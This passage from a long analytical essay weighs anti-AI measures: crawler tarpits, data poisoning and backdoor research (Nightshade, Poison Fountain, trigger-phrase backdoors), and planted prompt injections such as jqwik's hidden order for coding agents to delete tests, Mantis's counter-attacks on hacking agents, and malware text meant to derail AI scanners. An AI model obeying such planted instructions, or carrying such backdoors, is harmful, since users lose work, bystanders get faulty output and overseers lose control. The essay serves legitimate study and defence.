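| Crawler | Total requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
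| SemrushBot (search marketing) | 45.7 million | 1,043,673 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |
| Applebot | 29.7 million | 15,069 |
| Googlebot Mobile | 5.5 million | 1 |

Silvers writes in his summary that the top five crawlers made more than 75% of requests, but by his own counts they made about 60%. The low numbers in the last column don't prove that a company ignored robots.txt, since it may share one copy of the file among several crawlers. OpenAI's separate search crawler requested the file 194,888 times.

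Still, OpenAI's GPTBot made about a million requests a day to Silvers's fake company, which counts against the prediction that serious crawlers would leave a tarpit. One Hackaday reader had argued that a crawler dumb enough to get stuck was unlikely to be running at scale, and a United Nations University overview repeated a report that OpenAI's crawler had escaped Nepenthes.

The crawlers stayed, but a million wasted requests a day may not matter much to OpenAI. In March 2025 Cloudflare was counting more than 50 billion AI crawler requests a day across its network. Silvers's site averaged under 7 million a day from all crawlers together, or roughly one for every 7,500 that Cloudflare counted.

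### Why some crawlers leave

A well-built crawler limits how many pages it takes from one site and how long it waits for a response, and it tests whether the text is worth keeping. Engineers needed such limits long before Nepenthes, because an ordinary online calendar with a "next month" link can also produce endless pages. Slow responses have little effect on a large crawler, since it can download from thousands of other sites in the meantime. Aaron B conceded to 404 Media that the crawlers work at massive scale, and claimed only that the trapped part still wastes resources.

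Badly built crawlers do get stuck. Another Hackaday reader, who had written a slow trap, found that it held some bots for days because they seemed to have no time limit. Tarpits therefore work best against careless operators, who may also cause small sites the most trouble. A tarpit that makes a crawler give up on a site still satisfies an owner who wants to be left alone, though not one who wants to waste an AI company's money.

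### What a tarpit costs its owner

According to the documentation for iocaine 3.5.1, generating garbage takes about as many resources as serving a stored file. Figures from Nagy's own server on a quiet day support this. During the interview, the server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from trapped bots, and iocaine was using about a quarter of one processor core.

Earlier that week, however, a wave of bots had sent about 4,000 requests a second to Nagy's server, which could answer only about 600. At one point 20,000 connections were waiting, and the site was offline for a few hours. Nagy, who wrote the tarpit, reduced the load by going back to blocking, having the proxy cut off requests for maze pages without answering them.

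Other small operators have had the same problem. The blogger at vulpinecitrus.info, who runs a few services for friends on a rented server with one processor, reported in April 2026 that generating and delivering the garbage overloaded it. On 24 April, more than two million network addresses sent about five million bot requests, or roughly 2.5 each, which makes blocking by address difficult. The blogger still credits Iocaine with protecting the real services behind it, but concluded that "at some point, we have to block stuff". Another operator, soblow, wrote that the trap had worked "too well" and that crawlers were flooding the server.

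These are enthusiasts' reports about their own machines, and they don't show whether the traps drew extra traffic or the crawlers would have come anyway. Silvers's result suggests that endless pages do attract crawlers, since nobody had much reason to visit an imaginary company's site.

Simon Wistow, co-founder of the content delivery company Fastly, raises the same worry in Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*. He imagines an owner who traps a dumb bot and finds five days later that it has looked at 20 million pages at the owner's expense. Digiday suggests that for larger sites with expensive pages and real revenue at stake, the higher costs for scrapers and the satisfaction of fighting back can justify the experiment. A site that is cheap to serve would probably do better to refuse the crawler's requests.

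### Search engines, archives and other bystanders

Owners who depend on search traffic risk losing it, as well as processor time. OSnews warned that Nepenthes will "definitely get you removed from search results". The usual reply is that robots.txt can warn well-behaved crawlers away. In *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), an operator describes using the file to forbid everything, so that only crawlers that ignore it risk being trapped. Hopkins's trap gave a similar warning in 2013. This seems a fair answer, though forbidding everything also keeps out search engines. Readers of Hackaday and OSnews suggested forbidding only the trap.

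Not every owner gives such a warning. Zhang and colleagues found that the owner of the public Nepenthes maze they examined asked crawlers to avoid only its download directories. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many AI training datasets, had stored 495 different pages of the maze without violating any request to stay out.

Iocaine can harm bystanders by misjudging which visitors to trap. Of the four busiest addresses in the vulpinecitrus.info report, three belonged to Google's network, which may mean that the maze was catching Google's search crawler. Diverting a visitor can be worse than blocking it, because a web archive may save the nonsense as the site's real content instead of recording an error. AI Labyrinth is the most careful of the three, since Cloudflare exempts verified crawlers and marks the fake pages so that search engines don't index them. Its safety still depends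 on how well Cloudflare tells visitors apart.

Nagy told the podcast that, besides wasting crawlers' time, he had served some trapped visitors a page that crashed their browsers. He also said that some crawlers use malware to work through real browsers. If he is right, some of the browsers he crashed may have belonged to people who did not know a crawler was using them.

### Energy, scale and protest

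One OSnews reader objected that a tarpit burns fossil fuels at both ends for no material gain. Another replied that it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. Both could be right, because tarpits vary widely in the resources they use. Hopkins's slow trap needed about 1.5 kilobytes of memory per connection and sent almost nothing. Silvers's fast one peaked at around 1,500 requests a second and, before compression, 1.5 gigabits a second. A slow trap wastes little energy, but it also uses up very little of a large crawler's resources.

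Wistow responds to the objection about scale by saying that the real targets are smaller scrapers that currently pay almost nothing per page. He argues that if a start-up could burn through its funding in one crawl, its business would no longer be viable. He reported initial success at some large online shops but named none of them. Frederick Jahn, an AI developer quoted in the same article, called the method a gimmick because stealthy scrapers often never see the maze. The vulpinecitrus.info logs provide some support for his criticism. On 28 April the share of requests that Iocaine classed as bots fell below 79%, which the operator attributed to bots getting better at avoiding detection.

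Some people value tarpits mainly as a political statement. Aaron B described Nepenthes to 404 Media as partly an artwork and an expression of rage, and said that "we have to start causing real pain to those above" for anything to change. OSnews doubted that it would stop anyone but found it "joyfully cathartic", and United Nations University lists "symbolic resistance" among the strengths of tarpits. The political description fits Nepenthes well, at least when an owner runs it to waste as much computing as possible, but it fits Iocaine and AI Labyrinth less well because both keep some crawlers away from real pages. Protest is a good reason to do something harmless, but a weak justification for harming other people.

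### Wasting time and spoiling training data

Zhang and colleagues distinguish tarpits, which use up a crawler's time and bandwidth, from data poisoning, which is meant to make a model worse. Many tools do some of both. In January 2025, nonsense text was an optional extra in Nepenthes. YunoHost's *Nepenthes*, a software catalogue entry for version 2.7, describes it as a standard part of the tool, included in the hope of damaging models. Iocaine's documentation includes a call to make "AI poisoning the norm".

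Whether or not the law counts wasted time as damage, a tarpit mainly wastes the time of whoever sent the crawler, and that person can stop it by setting a limit on the crawl. The tarpit's text can spread much further. Zhang and colleagues found a Nepenthes page from early 2025 in FineWeb, a released dataset for training language models, whose users may never have crawled anyone's site. One page of babble will hardly hurt them, but the tarpit's owner cannot withdraw it.

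Serving garbage text is also hard to justify as necessary. A site owner under heavy load needs to keep crawlers away from the real pages, and AI Labyrinth does that with true statements. Nagy first sent crawlers the script of the animated film *Bee Movie*. This stopped working because he could no longer recognise enough of the bots, and garbage would not have fixed that. Garbage takes less computing power to produce than new factual text, which matters on a small server, but an owner who serves it to spoil a model is doing more than protecting the site.

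## Data poisoning: material meant to damage a model

Data poisoning is meant to damage a model, whereas garbage from a tarpit sometimes ends up in training data as a by-product. Poisoning may affect millions of users, and the defender cannot choose which ones. The three best-known tools, Glaze, Nightshade and Poison Fountain, differ greatly in purpose and effectiveness.

### How a web page ends up in a model's answers

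A developer collects pages with its own crawlers or takes them from a public archive such as Common Crawl. Software then filters the collection, but this doesn't establish whether a page is true. According to Zhang and colleagues, text filtering software usually extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and drops near-duplicates. Some developers add a classifier that scores how good a page looks. Builders of image datasets tend to do less, and mostly check that a picture roughly matches its caption.

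During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more likely. An image generator learns in a broadly similar way from pictures and captions. The finished model doesn't store each page separately, so its developer can't simply delete a bad page from it. Every user relies on the same parameters, so a mistake learned from one website can appear in an answer to any of them.

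Developers and hobbyists also fine-tune models, which means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Each of these examples affects the model much more than an example in the original training does.

### Glaze: making an artist's work useless for imitation

People copy a particular artist's style by fine-tuning an image model on that artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explained in *Glaze* that someone with as few as 20 pictures and a cheap graphics card could do this in under 20 minutes. Many artists find customers by posting samples online, so they would lose commissions if they withdrew all their work. The same University of Chicago group built Glaze, a tool that changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that shift how an image model represents its style. A model fine-tuned on the treated pictures should then produce work in the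 wrong style.

The group surveyed 1,156 artists and showed them examples of the results. About 93% rated the protection successful. The figure was still 87% when an artist had treated only a quarter of their online work, and above 85% when the imitator tried countermeasures.

Those 2023 results depended on how the group did its fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues used a different, widely available fine-tuning program. They trained models on 18 treated pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Paid online workers then compared the output with that of models trained on the untreated originals. The workers would prefer the imitation made from treated pictures about half the time if Glaze had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

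The workers preferred it 30% of the time, although the researchers had made no attempt to get around Glaze. When the researchers first processed the pictures with ordinary image tools, the median across artists rose to about 40%. The workers were not artists, and most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools failing. But most of the artists' customers are not artists either. Protection also varied a lot between artists, who had no way to check how well it worked for them.

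The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against those methods. It can't help with pictures that somebody has already downloaded, and an imitator can keep any protected picture until there is a better way to remove the protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that general-purpose image-editing models now remove six kinds of protection, including Mist, a tool with the same purpose as Glaze. More capable models removed them better, so the artist's position will probably get worse.

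### Nightshade: making a model mislearn a concept

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the same Chicago group, describes altered pictures meant to damage the general model that everyone starts from. The pictures look normal to people but teach a model to confuse one thing with another. In the main example, Stable Diffusion XL learned to draw a cow when asked for a car, and 50 altered pictures were usually enough. Across four models, the attack succeeded at least 84% of the time with 200 pictures.

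Such small numbers can work because even a huge dataset has few pictures of any one thing. Only about 0.1% of the captions in one popular dataset of 600 million pictures mention a dog. However, most of the models were trained on the altered pictures in an update with about 100,000 clean ones, which is tiny by commercial standards. The number of altered pictures required also rose with the number of clean ones, and averaged 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. For dogs in the full dataset, 2% would be at least 12,000 pictures, far more than any one artist is likely to post.

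The damage also spread to related requests. Poisoning "dog" spoiled "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected requests for the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse overall than an image generator from 2017.

The group tried several ways of filtering out Nightshade pictures, and none helped much. *LightShed*, a later paper by Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger, presents a detection program that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the alteration. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster warned that artists who use tools like Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used for training.

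Before LightShed existed, Shawn Shan, Nightshade's lead author, addressed the possibility that companies would filter out poisoned pictures. "In some sense, we also win in those cases," he told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade*, because the company removes pictures that the artist didn't want it to use. That holds only if the company discards the pictures. LightShed makes it possible to clean them and train on them anyway, though a company that did so could hardly say it had missed the artist's objection.

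### Poison Fountain: damaging models in general

Poison Fountain is meant to damage AI systems, not to protect artwork. On the project's website, its members agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project generates an endless supply of faulty material, much of it computer code with logic errors, and asks website owners to pass it to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported the launch in January 2026 and cited an insider's claim that the members work for major American AI companies. Zhang and colleagues date the release to December 2025.

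The researchers collected 2,000 of Poison Fountain's responses in August 2026, and three people checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one error in 68% of the sample, such as a false statement or code that did the reverse of what it should. The researchers then ran the code through the public filters for StarCoder2, a family of models that write programs. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. These filters check form and aren't meant to catch bugs, and some of the ordinary code must have had bugs too. The hand check covered only Poison Fountain's output, so the study doesn't show how much more error-prone it is than the code programmers ordinarily publish. Filters kept less of the prose, between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on which of three sets the researchers used.

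Very little of the material seems to have reached Common Crawl. In six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, the archive stored 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's server. It had no record of the one independent site that Zhang and colleagues could check. AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so they may have more. The StarCoder2 result also assumes that someone uploads the code to public repositories, where such models get their training files. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any Poison Fountain material, so they have not shown that it damages one.

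### Why 250 documents are not enough for general sabotage

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) can make Poison Fountain's task look easy. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor, a flaw that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make it answer one trigger phrase with gibberish.

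The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 200 means that each next piece of text is, on average, as hard to guess as one of 200 equally likely options. They compared the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

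But a backdoor is almost the opposite of general damage. Souly and colleagues wanted the models to behave normally unless a user typed the trigger phrase, and the models did.

A trigger phrase is also unusually easy to corrupt, because nothing else in the training data shows what should follow it. Faulty code for sorting a list competes with many correct examples. Nightshade similarly found that more altered pictures were needed when there were more clean ones. Another problem for Poison Fountain is that its errors vary from one document to the next. The 250 documents all taught the same thing, while hundreds of unrelated mistakes probably don't have such a consistent effect.

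The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data, so they did not have to get them past a crawler or a filter. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

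The finding could still lead to harm. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model so that a trigger made it comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Such a flaw could help someone secretly control a model, but it does little to make the model useless.

### Who talks about poisoning, and who does it

To see who takes part, Zhang and colleagues also searched 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. They found 3,312 that proposed or discussed concrete action against AI. Many were about detecting AI-written essays or blocking crawlers. Only 151 of the 3,312, or 4.6%, concerned data poisoning, although the researchers put most posts about Nightshade in a separate category with Glaze. Those two tools had 465 and 446 mentions, compared with 64 for Poison Fountain.

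Poison Fountain has its own Reddit community, where its developer wrote more than half of the posts. Claims that the tool works appeared in 39.5% of the threads there and doubts in 16.3%. Of 465 threads about nine anti-AI tools of various kinds, only 57 included a claim that someone had deployed one.

The people interested in these tools don't seem to be the angriest. Within the same community, people who posted about taking action were less likely than others to post abuse. Zhang and colleagues also found 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised image protection, poisoning or tarpits. Six doubted that the tools work, and none objected to them in principle.

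Reddit is poor evidence of how many people use the tools without posting about them. *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025) puts downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million. Downloads don't show how many treated pictures are online, but the figure suggests that far more people want to protect their own pictures than want to break AI models in general.

### Who bears the harm

The developer is the intended target and is often the party best able to cope. It can pay for better filters or, if the model is already damaged, go back to an earlier version. A university group that can afford only one training run lacks these options, even though it may never have crawled the defender's site.

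Shan and colleagues write that Nightshade is meant to change a model's behaviour for all its users. Someone who asks for a picture of a car and gets a cow loses a few minutes and can see the mistake. Faulty code is more dangerous because it can look right. If a programmer accepts it into a payroll system, the people paid the wrong amount may never have used AI. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of how the public can put pressure on technology companies, raises the same worry about poisoning systems that help disabled people, block hate speech or support medical decisions. It also points out that poisoning is inherently deceptive, and leaves open whether it could break laws such as the CFAA.

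TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The better the poison works, the greater that risk. If Poison Fountain has the effect its makers want, it will hurt a great many people who had no part in the dispute, so its supporters can't claim both that it will cripple AI models and that bystanders have little to fear.

Glaze largely avoids this problem. Even if it worked perfectly, it would mainly hinder people trying to imitate the protected artist, and people who use the general model for something else should see little difference.

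Nightshade is somewhere in between, partly because people other than artists can use it. The Nightshade paper raises the possibility that a carmaker could make a model draw that company's cars whenever someone asked for a luxury car, or that Disney could use the tool to protect its characters. When Keegan asked about these uses, Shan accepted that companies' use of it might cause "some collateral damage", but thought this worth it to give artists a way to fight back. That seems reasonable while the damage is limited to odd pictures, but it would be much harder to defend if the damage affected code or medical facts.

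### "Only those who copy without permission are exposed"

Defenders of poisoning reply that a developer who asks first will never take the poisoned material. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Nightshade. Shan and colleagues present the tool as a way to penalize developers who ignore a refusal, since artists can't reliably tell when a company has disregarded robots.txt. An artist who posts a clear refusal alongside the treated pictures has given fair warning.

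Even then, the reply applies only to whoever did the copying, and the model's users copied nothing. Copying without permission is also not always wrong. European law, for example, has an exception for scientific research.

The reply is less convincing for Poison Fountain. When Zhang and colleagues requested robots.txt from the project's own server, they got generated material back, so a crawler designed to obey the rules would have found no refusal there. Websites that pass the material on may publish proper refusals of their own. But the project exists to damage AI, so it fails if crawlers stay away, which is the result an artist using Nightshade wants. Supporters of Poison Fountain might call it civil disobedience, but it is hard for them to argue that they are protecting their own work.

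The reply fails for openly licensed material, because the licence gives permission in advance. StarCoder2's developers selected code partly by its licence. Deliberately faulty code published under an open licence would reach the developers who had checked that they were allowed to use it. According to Zhang and colleagues, a tool already exists that automatically uploads poisoned code to GitHub, where human programmers also look for code.

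The faulty code would also harm everyone who keeps to the conditions of open licences, although a defender could fairly complain that AI companies often break them, for example by not naming the author. Open licences usually say that the author doesn't promise the code will work. That protects someone who makes an honest mistake, but it is a poor excuse for planting a fault.

Research datasets are an even clearer case, since their publishers want people to download them. Zhang and colleagues found a page from a tarpit in FineWeb, a public training dataset. A scientist who uses FineWeb never visited the tarpit's site and had no chance to see any refusal it might have posted.

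Honest users may also fail to notice that something is wrong. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, altered open datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made them available to three AI research agents. The agents reported the false finding without a caveat in 49.56% of 450 runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6%. The researchers were studying fraud, and the agents looked the data up instead of training on it, so these figures don't measure what a defender's poison does to a model.

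Careful checks of each dataset's origin stopped the agents from reporting the false findings without a caveat, but the agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs. A defender who poisoned a shared dataset would force such checks on scientists who were entitled to use it.

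## Hidden instructions aimed at ordinary users' agents

An instruction planted for an AI agent can take effect within seconds on the user's computer, whereas poisoned training data can take months to affect anyone, if it ever does. In May 2026 the developer of a Java testing library planted such an instruction for coding agents. The security company Snyk called it the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection against the people who download his software.

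### Why agents obey, and who pays

An agent can mistake text it reads for an order from its user, because both reach the model in the same form. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, contrasts this with traditional software, which keeps its instructions strictly separate from the data it works on. If a spreadsheet cell contains an order to delete a file, nothing happens. Developers of language models label the user's words and train the model to give them more weight. This makes the model less likely to obey a stranger's text, but it is a learned tendency and sometimes fails.

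Agents read large amounts of untrusted web content as part of their normal work, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A coding agent also reads other people's source code, error messages and the output of every program it runs. If a test fails, the agent has to read the output to find out why, so it can't skip all text from outside.

Agents give some files more authority than others. Many software projects include a file, often named AGENTS.md, in which the owners tell coding agents how to work on the project. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, trusts such files by design. A malicious library that alters the file can therefore give Codex instructions that it trusts, and NVIDIA's security team built such a library to test the danger.

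A coding agent can usually change and delete its user's files because its work requires it. If it obeys a planted instruction to delete them, the user loses the work and may also pay the agent's developer for the computing time spent on the deletion and the repair. The developer's servers are untouched. The developer might lose customers or perhaps face a legal claim, though Snyk lists the developer's liability among the unanswered questions.

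### The jqwik release

Johannes Link, a German developer, wrote the library, jqwik, for property-based testing. A programmer states a rule, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and jqwik tries many generated inputs, rather than a few examples, to find one that breaks it. Java projects download jqwik automatically from Maven Central, a public repository of libraries, and some get it only because another library they use depends on it.

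Link had already made his opposition to generative AI public. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* quotes an essay in which he objected to its energy use, electronic waste, the misinformation it spreads and its "dubious handling of intellectual property". Link says he also put an anti-AI clause on jqwik's website and GitHub page. The clause strongly discouraged using version 1.10 or later with any AI agent, and the release notes included a similar line under "Breaking Changes".

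Version 1.10.0 reached Maven Central on 25 May. Whenever it ran tests, it printed an instruction for coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. It then erased the instruction from interactive terminals, so a programmer watching the tests run would not see it. The instruction remained in saved logs and in the output that coding agents capture. Link later said he had added the erasure "because I personally do not want to see it". The purpose was plain from the public source code, but few people read the source code of a routine update.

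Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, found the line in a log two days later, after an automated service had updated the library. Batllet first suspected that an attacker had tampered with jqwik and took the file apart to check. In a report on GitHub, Batllet accepted that developers may keep agents out and objected only to the method, because the order was as destructive as it could be and gave no way to opt out. If an agent obeyed, "the party that bears the cost is not the agent" but the person whose work it deleted. Batllet suggested documenting the line, letting users switch it off, or replacing it with something harmless.

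According to OSnews, Link was willing to discuss this but first wanted to know whether he was talking to a person or a chatbot. Others joined in and called the line childish and illegal. Link replied, "Go ahead, sue me for my openly communicated resistance." Batllet stopped using jqwik.

Accounts differ on how open Link had been about his resistance to coding agents. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) says the release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour, but Link could point to a line about coding agents in the same notes. Both points fit Batllet's description, quoted by a reader on OSnews, that the notes gave the policy but not what the software did. After Batllet's report, Link amended the notes to include the full instruction and explain the erasure. Until then, a careful reader would have learned only that Link disliked agents, not that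 his library would tell them to delete things.

By Friday 29 May the project's website was advising people to stop using version 1.10.0, according to a Gizmodo report relayed in Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*. The replacement, version 1.10.1, prints a milder instruction that AI agents must not use the library and must ignore the results of its tests. The instruction is visible unless the user hides it. Link told Ars Technica that he was "getting threats from many sides" and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

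Snyk describes the new wording as non-destructive. It does leave the user's files alone, but an agent that ignores a failed test may tell its user that faulty code is finished.

### Whether any agent deleted anything

The clearest evidence comes from Batllet's own computer, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, flagged the line the first time it ran the tests, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. Snyk's answer to whether the injection worked is "Mostly no, from what's been reported". Link says there is no evidence that anyone lost anything.

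However, ThreatCluster's *Jqwik Developer Embeds Bot-Targeted Code Deletion in Testing Framework* (2026) states that many agents deleted their users' jqwik tests, and The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* reports that tests and logs disappeared. Both summarize other coverage, and neither names a victim. ThreatCluster also dates version 1.10.1 to 14 June, more than two weeks after it came out. TechSpot quotes HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, as saying that jqwik "also deleted tests written by the user". He gave no example and may have been describing the instruction rather than anything an agent did.

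The closest thing to a first-hand report is a complaint on jqwik's GitHub page titled "EMBEDDED MALWARE DESTROYED MONTHS OF WORK". Programmers who discussed it elsewhere found it hard to believe, partly because anyone who keeps a project on GitHub can normally restore an earlier version. Some suspected a hoax.

Nobody has shown that an agent deleted anything. A few users may have lost tests, blamed the agent, and never looked at the log. But the release angered many people, one of whom would probably have published the evidence if deletions had been common.

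Link deserves little credit for the lack of damage, because the agents prevented it. The line was also badly targeted, since any damage would hardly have affected the companies Link objects to most. Claude Code, made by one of the richest AI companies, resisted it. An agent that obeyed would more likely have been a cheap or outdated one, perhaps belonging to a student.

### Link's arguments

Link has defended the release as self-defence, a claim that depends on whether it was necessary and proportionate. He says he took legal advice in Germany. He also argues that he gave notice and that the order was meant to remove only what bots had added. In the GitHub discussion, he found it funny that supporters of generative AI would complain about "deliberately destroying someone's work", presumably because AI companies train their models on people's work without their consent.

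That last point is a fair criticism of the companies. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test did not train the model. The programmer may pay the company that did, which contributes a little to what Link opposes, but not enough to justify the loss of the programmer's work.

The notice is a better argument, and it sets jqwik apart from ordinary malware. But many of the people affected would never have seen the notice. Batllet's update came through an automated service, and someone who gets jqwik through another library may not know they have it.

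The notice was also not part of the licence. Link publishes jqwik under the Eclipse Public License 2.0, and several OSnews readers pointed out that this licence does not forbid use with AI agents. Someone who ignored the notice was disregarding Link's wishes but not breaking a condition of use. One reader replied that language models break the licence by reproducing code without the required statements. If so, Link has a complaint against whoever makes or distributes those copies, but a programmer whose agent only runs jqwik to test a program has not copied it into anything. Link could have chosen a licence that excludes agents, but jqwik would then not have been open source by the usual definition.

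The claim that the order had a narrow target is the weakest. Another OSnews reader compared the order to repossession, since it affected only projects that included Link's code. But the users of Link's library write their own tests. Some of those tests will be older than the AI clause, and people may have written them without any AI. Orders in ordinary language are also vague. Software that deletes files specifies which ones, but "all jqwik code" could mean the library, every test that uses it or, to a confused agent, the program that those tests check. Link had no control over which meaning an agent would choose.

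A user's carelessness doesn't excuse someone who sets out to exploit it. On Slashdot, many readers blamed the AI tools, or the people who let them run unchecked. One thought Link was doing everyone a service, because an agent that obeyed his instruction would also give its user's passwords to a criminal. This argument has some merit. Snyk, which is critical of the release, advises people to restrict which files an agent can change while it runs tests, and a user who takes no such precautions has been careless. But a harmless instruction would have exposed the same weakness.

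In Link's favour, he acted under his own name, and he replaced the order to delete within four days.

### Protest software, and a harmless use of the same trick

Developers had sabotaged their own libraries before. In January 2022 the developer of colors and faker, two popular JavaScript libraries, did so to protest against companies that used his work without paying. Programs that loaded the new version of colors got stuck in an endless loop. That March, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the developer of another JavaScript library, node-ipc, released a version that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Other developers that spring only made their libraries print anti-war messages.

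The code in colors and node-ipc did the damage itself, so it was likely to harm any target who ran it. jqwik only printed text, which posed no danger to people who ran their tests without an agent or whose agent ignored the line. Link's targets were also more closely related to his complaint. Using a coding agent at least supports the industry he opposes, whereas a programmer in Minsk might have hated the war as much as node-ipc's author did.

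Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp who now runs the open-source terminal program Ghostty, plants instructions for a milder purpose, which is to identify contributors who submit an agent's work without reading it. Maintainers like him receive many such submissions, and each one takes time to review. His instructions get an agent to leave a telltale sign in the proposed change. Contributors who check the change will find the sign and can remove it, so those who leave it in probably haven't looked. Agents follow the instructions because they trust a project's instruction file. The worst result for the contributor is embarrassment and a rejected contribution. A careful person might occasionally miss the sign, but the maintainer can ask whether they read the change.

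| | Effect if it works | What the person affected can see | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| colors (2022) | Programs stop working | The failure, at once | None |
| node-ipc (2022) | Overwrites files | Nothing until the files have changed | None |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | The agent deletes the user's tests and code | Nothing on a terminal, but the line is in saved logs | Against AI use; about deletion only after Batllet's report |
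| jqwik 1.10.1 | The agent ignores test results | The line, unless the user hides it | Against AI use, and that the output may confuse agents |
| Hashimoto's text | The agent marks the proposed change | The mark, on reading the change | The text is in a project file that contributors can read |

The effect of a hidden instruction matters most. Hashimoto's method depends on some contributors not noticing the text, but it leaves hardly anyone worse off. The deletion order would have been hard to defend even if Link had announced it from the start, because so many jqwik users would have missed the announcement. Hiding the order made matters worse, because a programmer who saw it appear might have stopped the agent in time.

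### Criminals use the same channel

Criminals plant instructions too. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that opens with text meant to make an AI scanner refuse or stop analyzing properly before it reaches the harmful code. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports real cases of instructions planted on web pages.

An agent that comes across such text usually has no way to check who wrote it or why. Snyk says of jqwik that a malicious actor would also hide destructive commands from people while exposing them to machines. Agent developers can't make an exception for protesters with a good cause, because criminals would pose as protesters. They have to teach their agents to resist all such orders. Link may have helped them do this, because on the day the line came to light, someone filed a second report suggesting it to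 the developers of Claude Code as a realistic test for their agent.

Destructive instructions are therefore likely to become less effective over time, and to do the most harm to people with the worst agents. An open request is more likely to work because it doesn't need to fool anyone. An agent can treat the author's objection as information, pass it on and let the user decide. When Imperial and colleagues added websites' rules and a legal warning to the prompt, five of the six models they tested stayed away from most of the sites with prohibitions.

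Some users will tell the agent to carry on anyway. A website can still block the agent, but a library runs on the user's own machine, where its author has far less control. That may be why Link told his critics that the line was "the best I can do".

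## Planted instructions that stop attacking agents

Defensive prompt injection is much easier to justify than jqwik's was, at least while the text only stops the agent. The programmers who used jqwik were entitled to let their agents read its output. An attacking agent is inside, or trying to enter, a system it has no right to access, and the text it reads there belongs to the defender. A company that hides such text among its private passwords will also affect few people by accident.

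Researchers have tried to make the agent stop, lead it to decoys (fake passwords, files or servers that no legitimate user needs), or turn it against the machine it runs on.

### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, one of the first such defences. Mantis runs decoy services with obvious weaknesses alongside a machine's real ones. When an agent breaks into a decoy, which an honest visitor is unlikely to do, Mantis adds instructions to the decoy's replies. In passive mode, the instructions send the agent into an endless set of fake folders. In active mode, they get the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer.

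The researchers counted a success only if the attack failed and the planned sabotage worked, and they reported a success rate above 95%. No agent that entered the fake folders turned back. However, they tested only one attacking program, which ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation that are now very old. It attacked three practice machines rated "very easy". Such machines are harder to defend this way, because the agent may break in before it finds the decoy. By November 2026, two of the Mantis researchers and others had written that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, *Say Shibboleth*, 2026).

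### Making the agent stop

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run filters that cut off dangerous conversations. Attackers disguise their requests to get past these safeguards. A defender can plant text that triggers the safeguards anyway.

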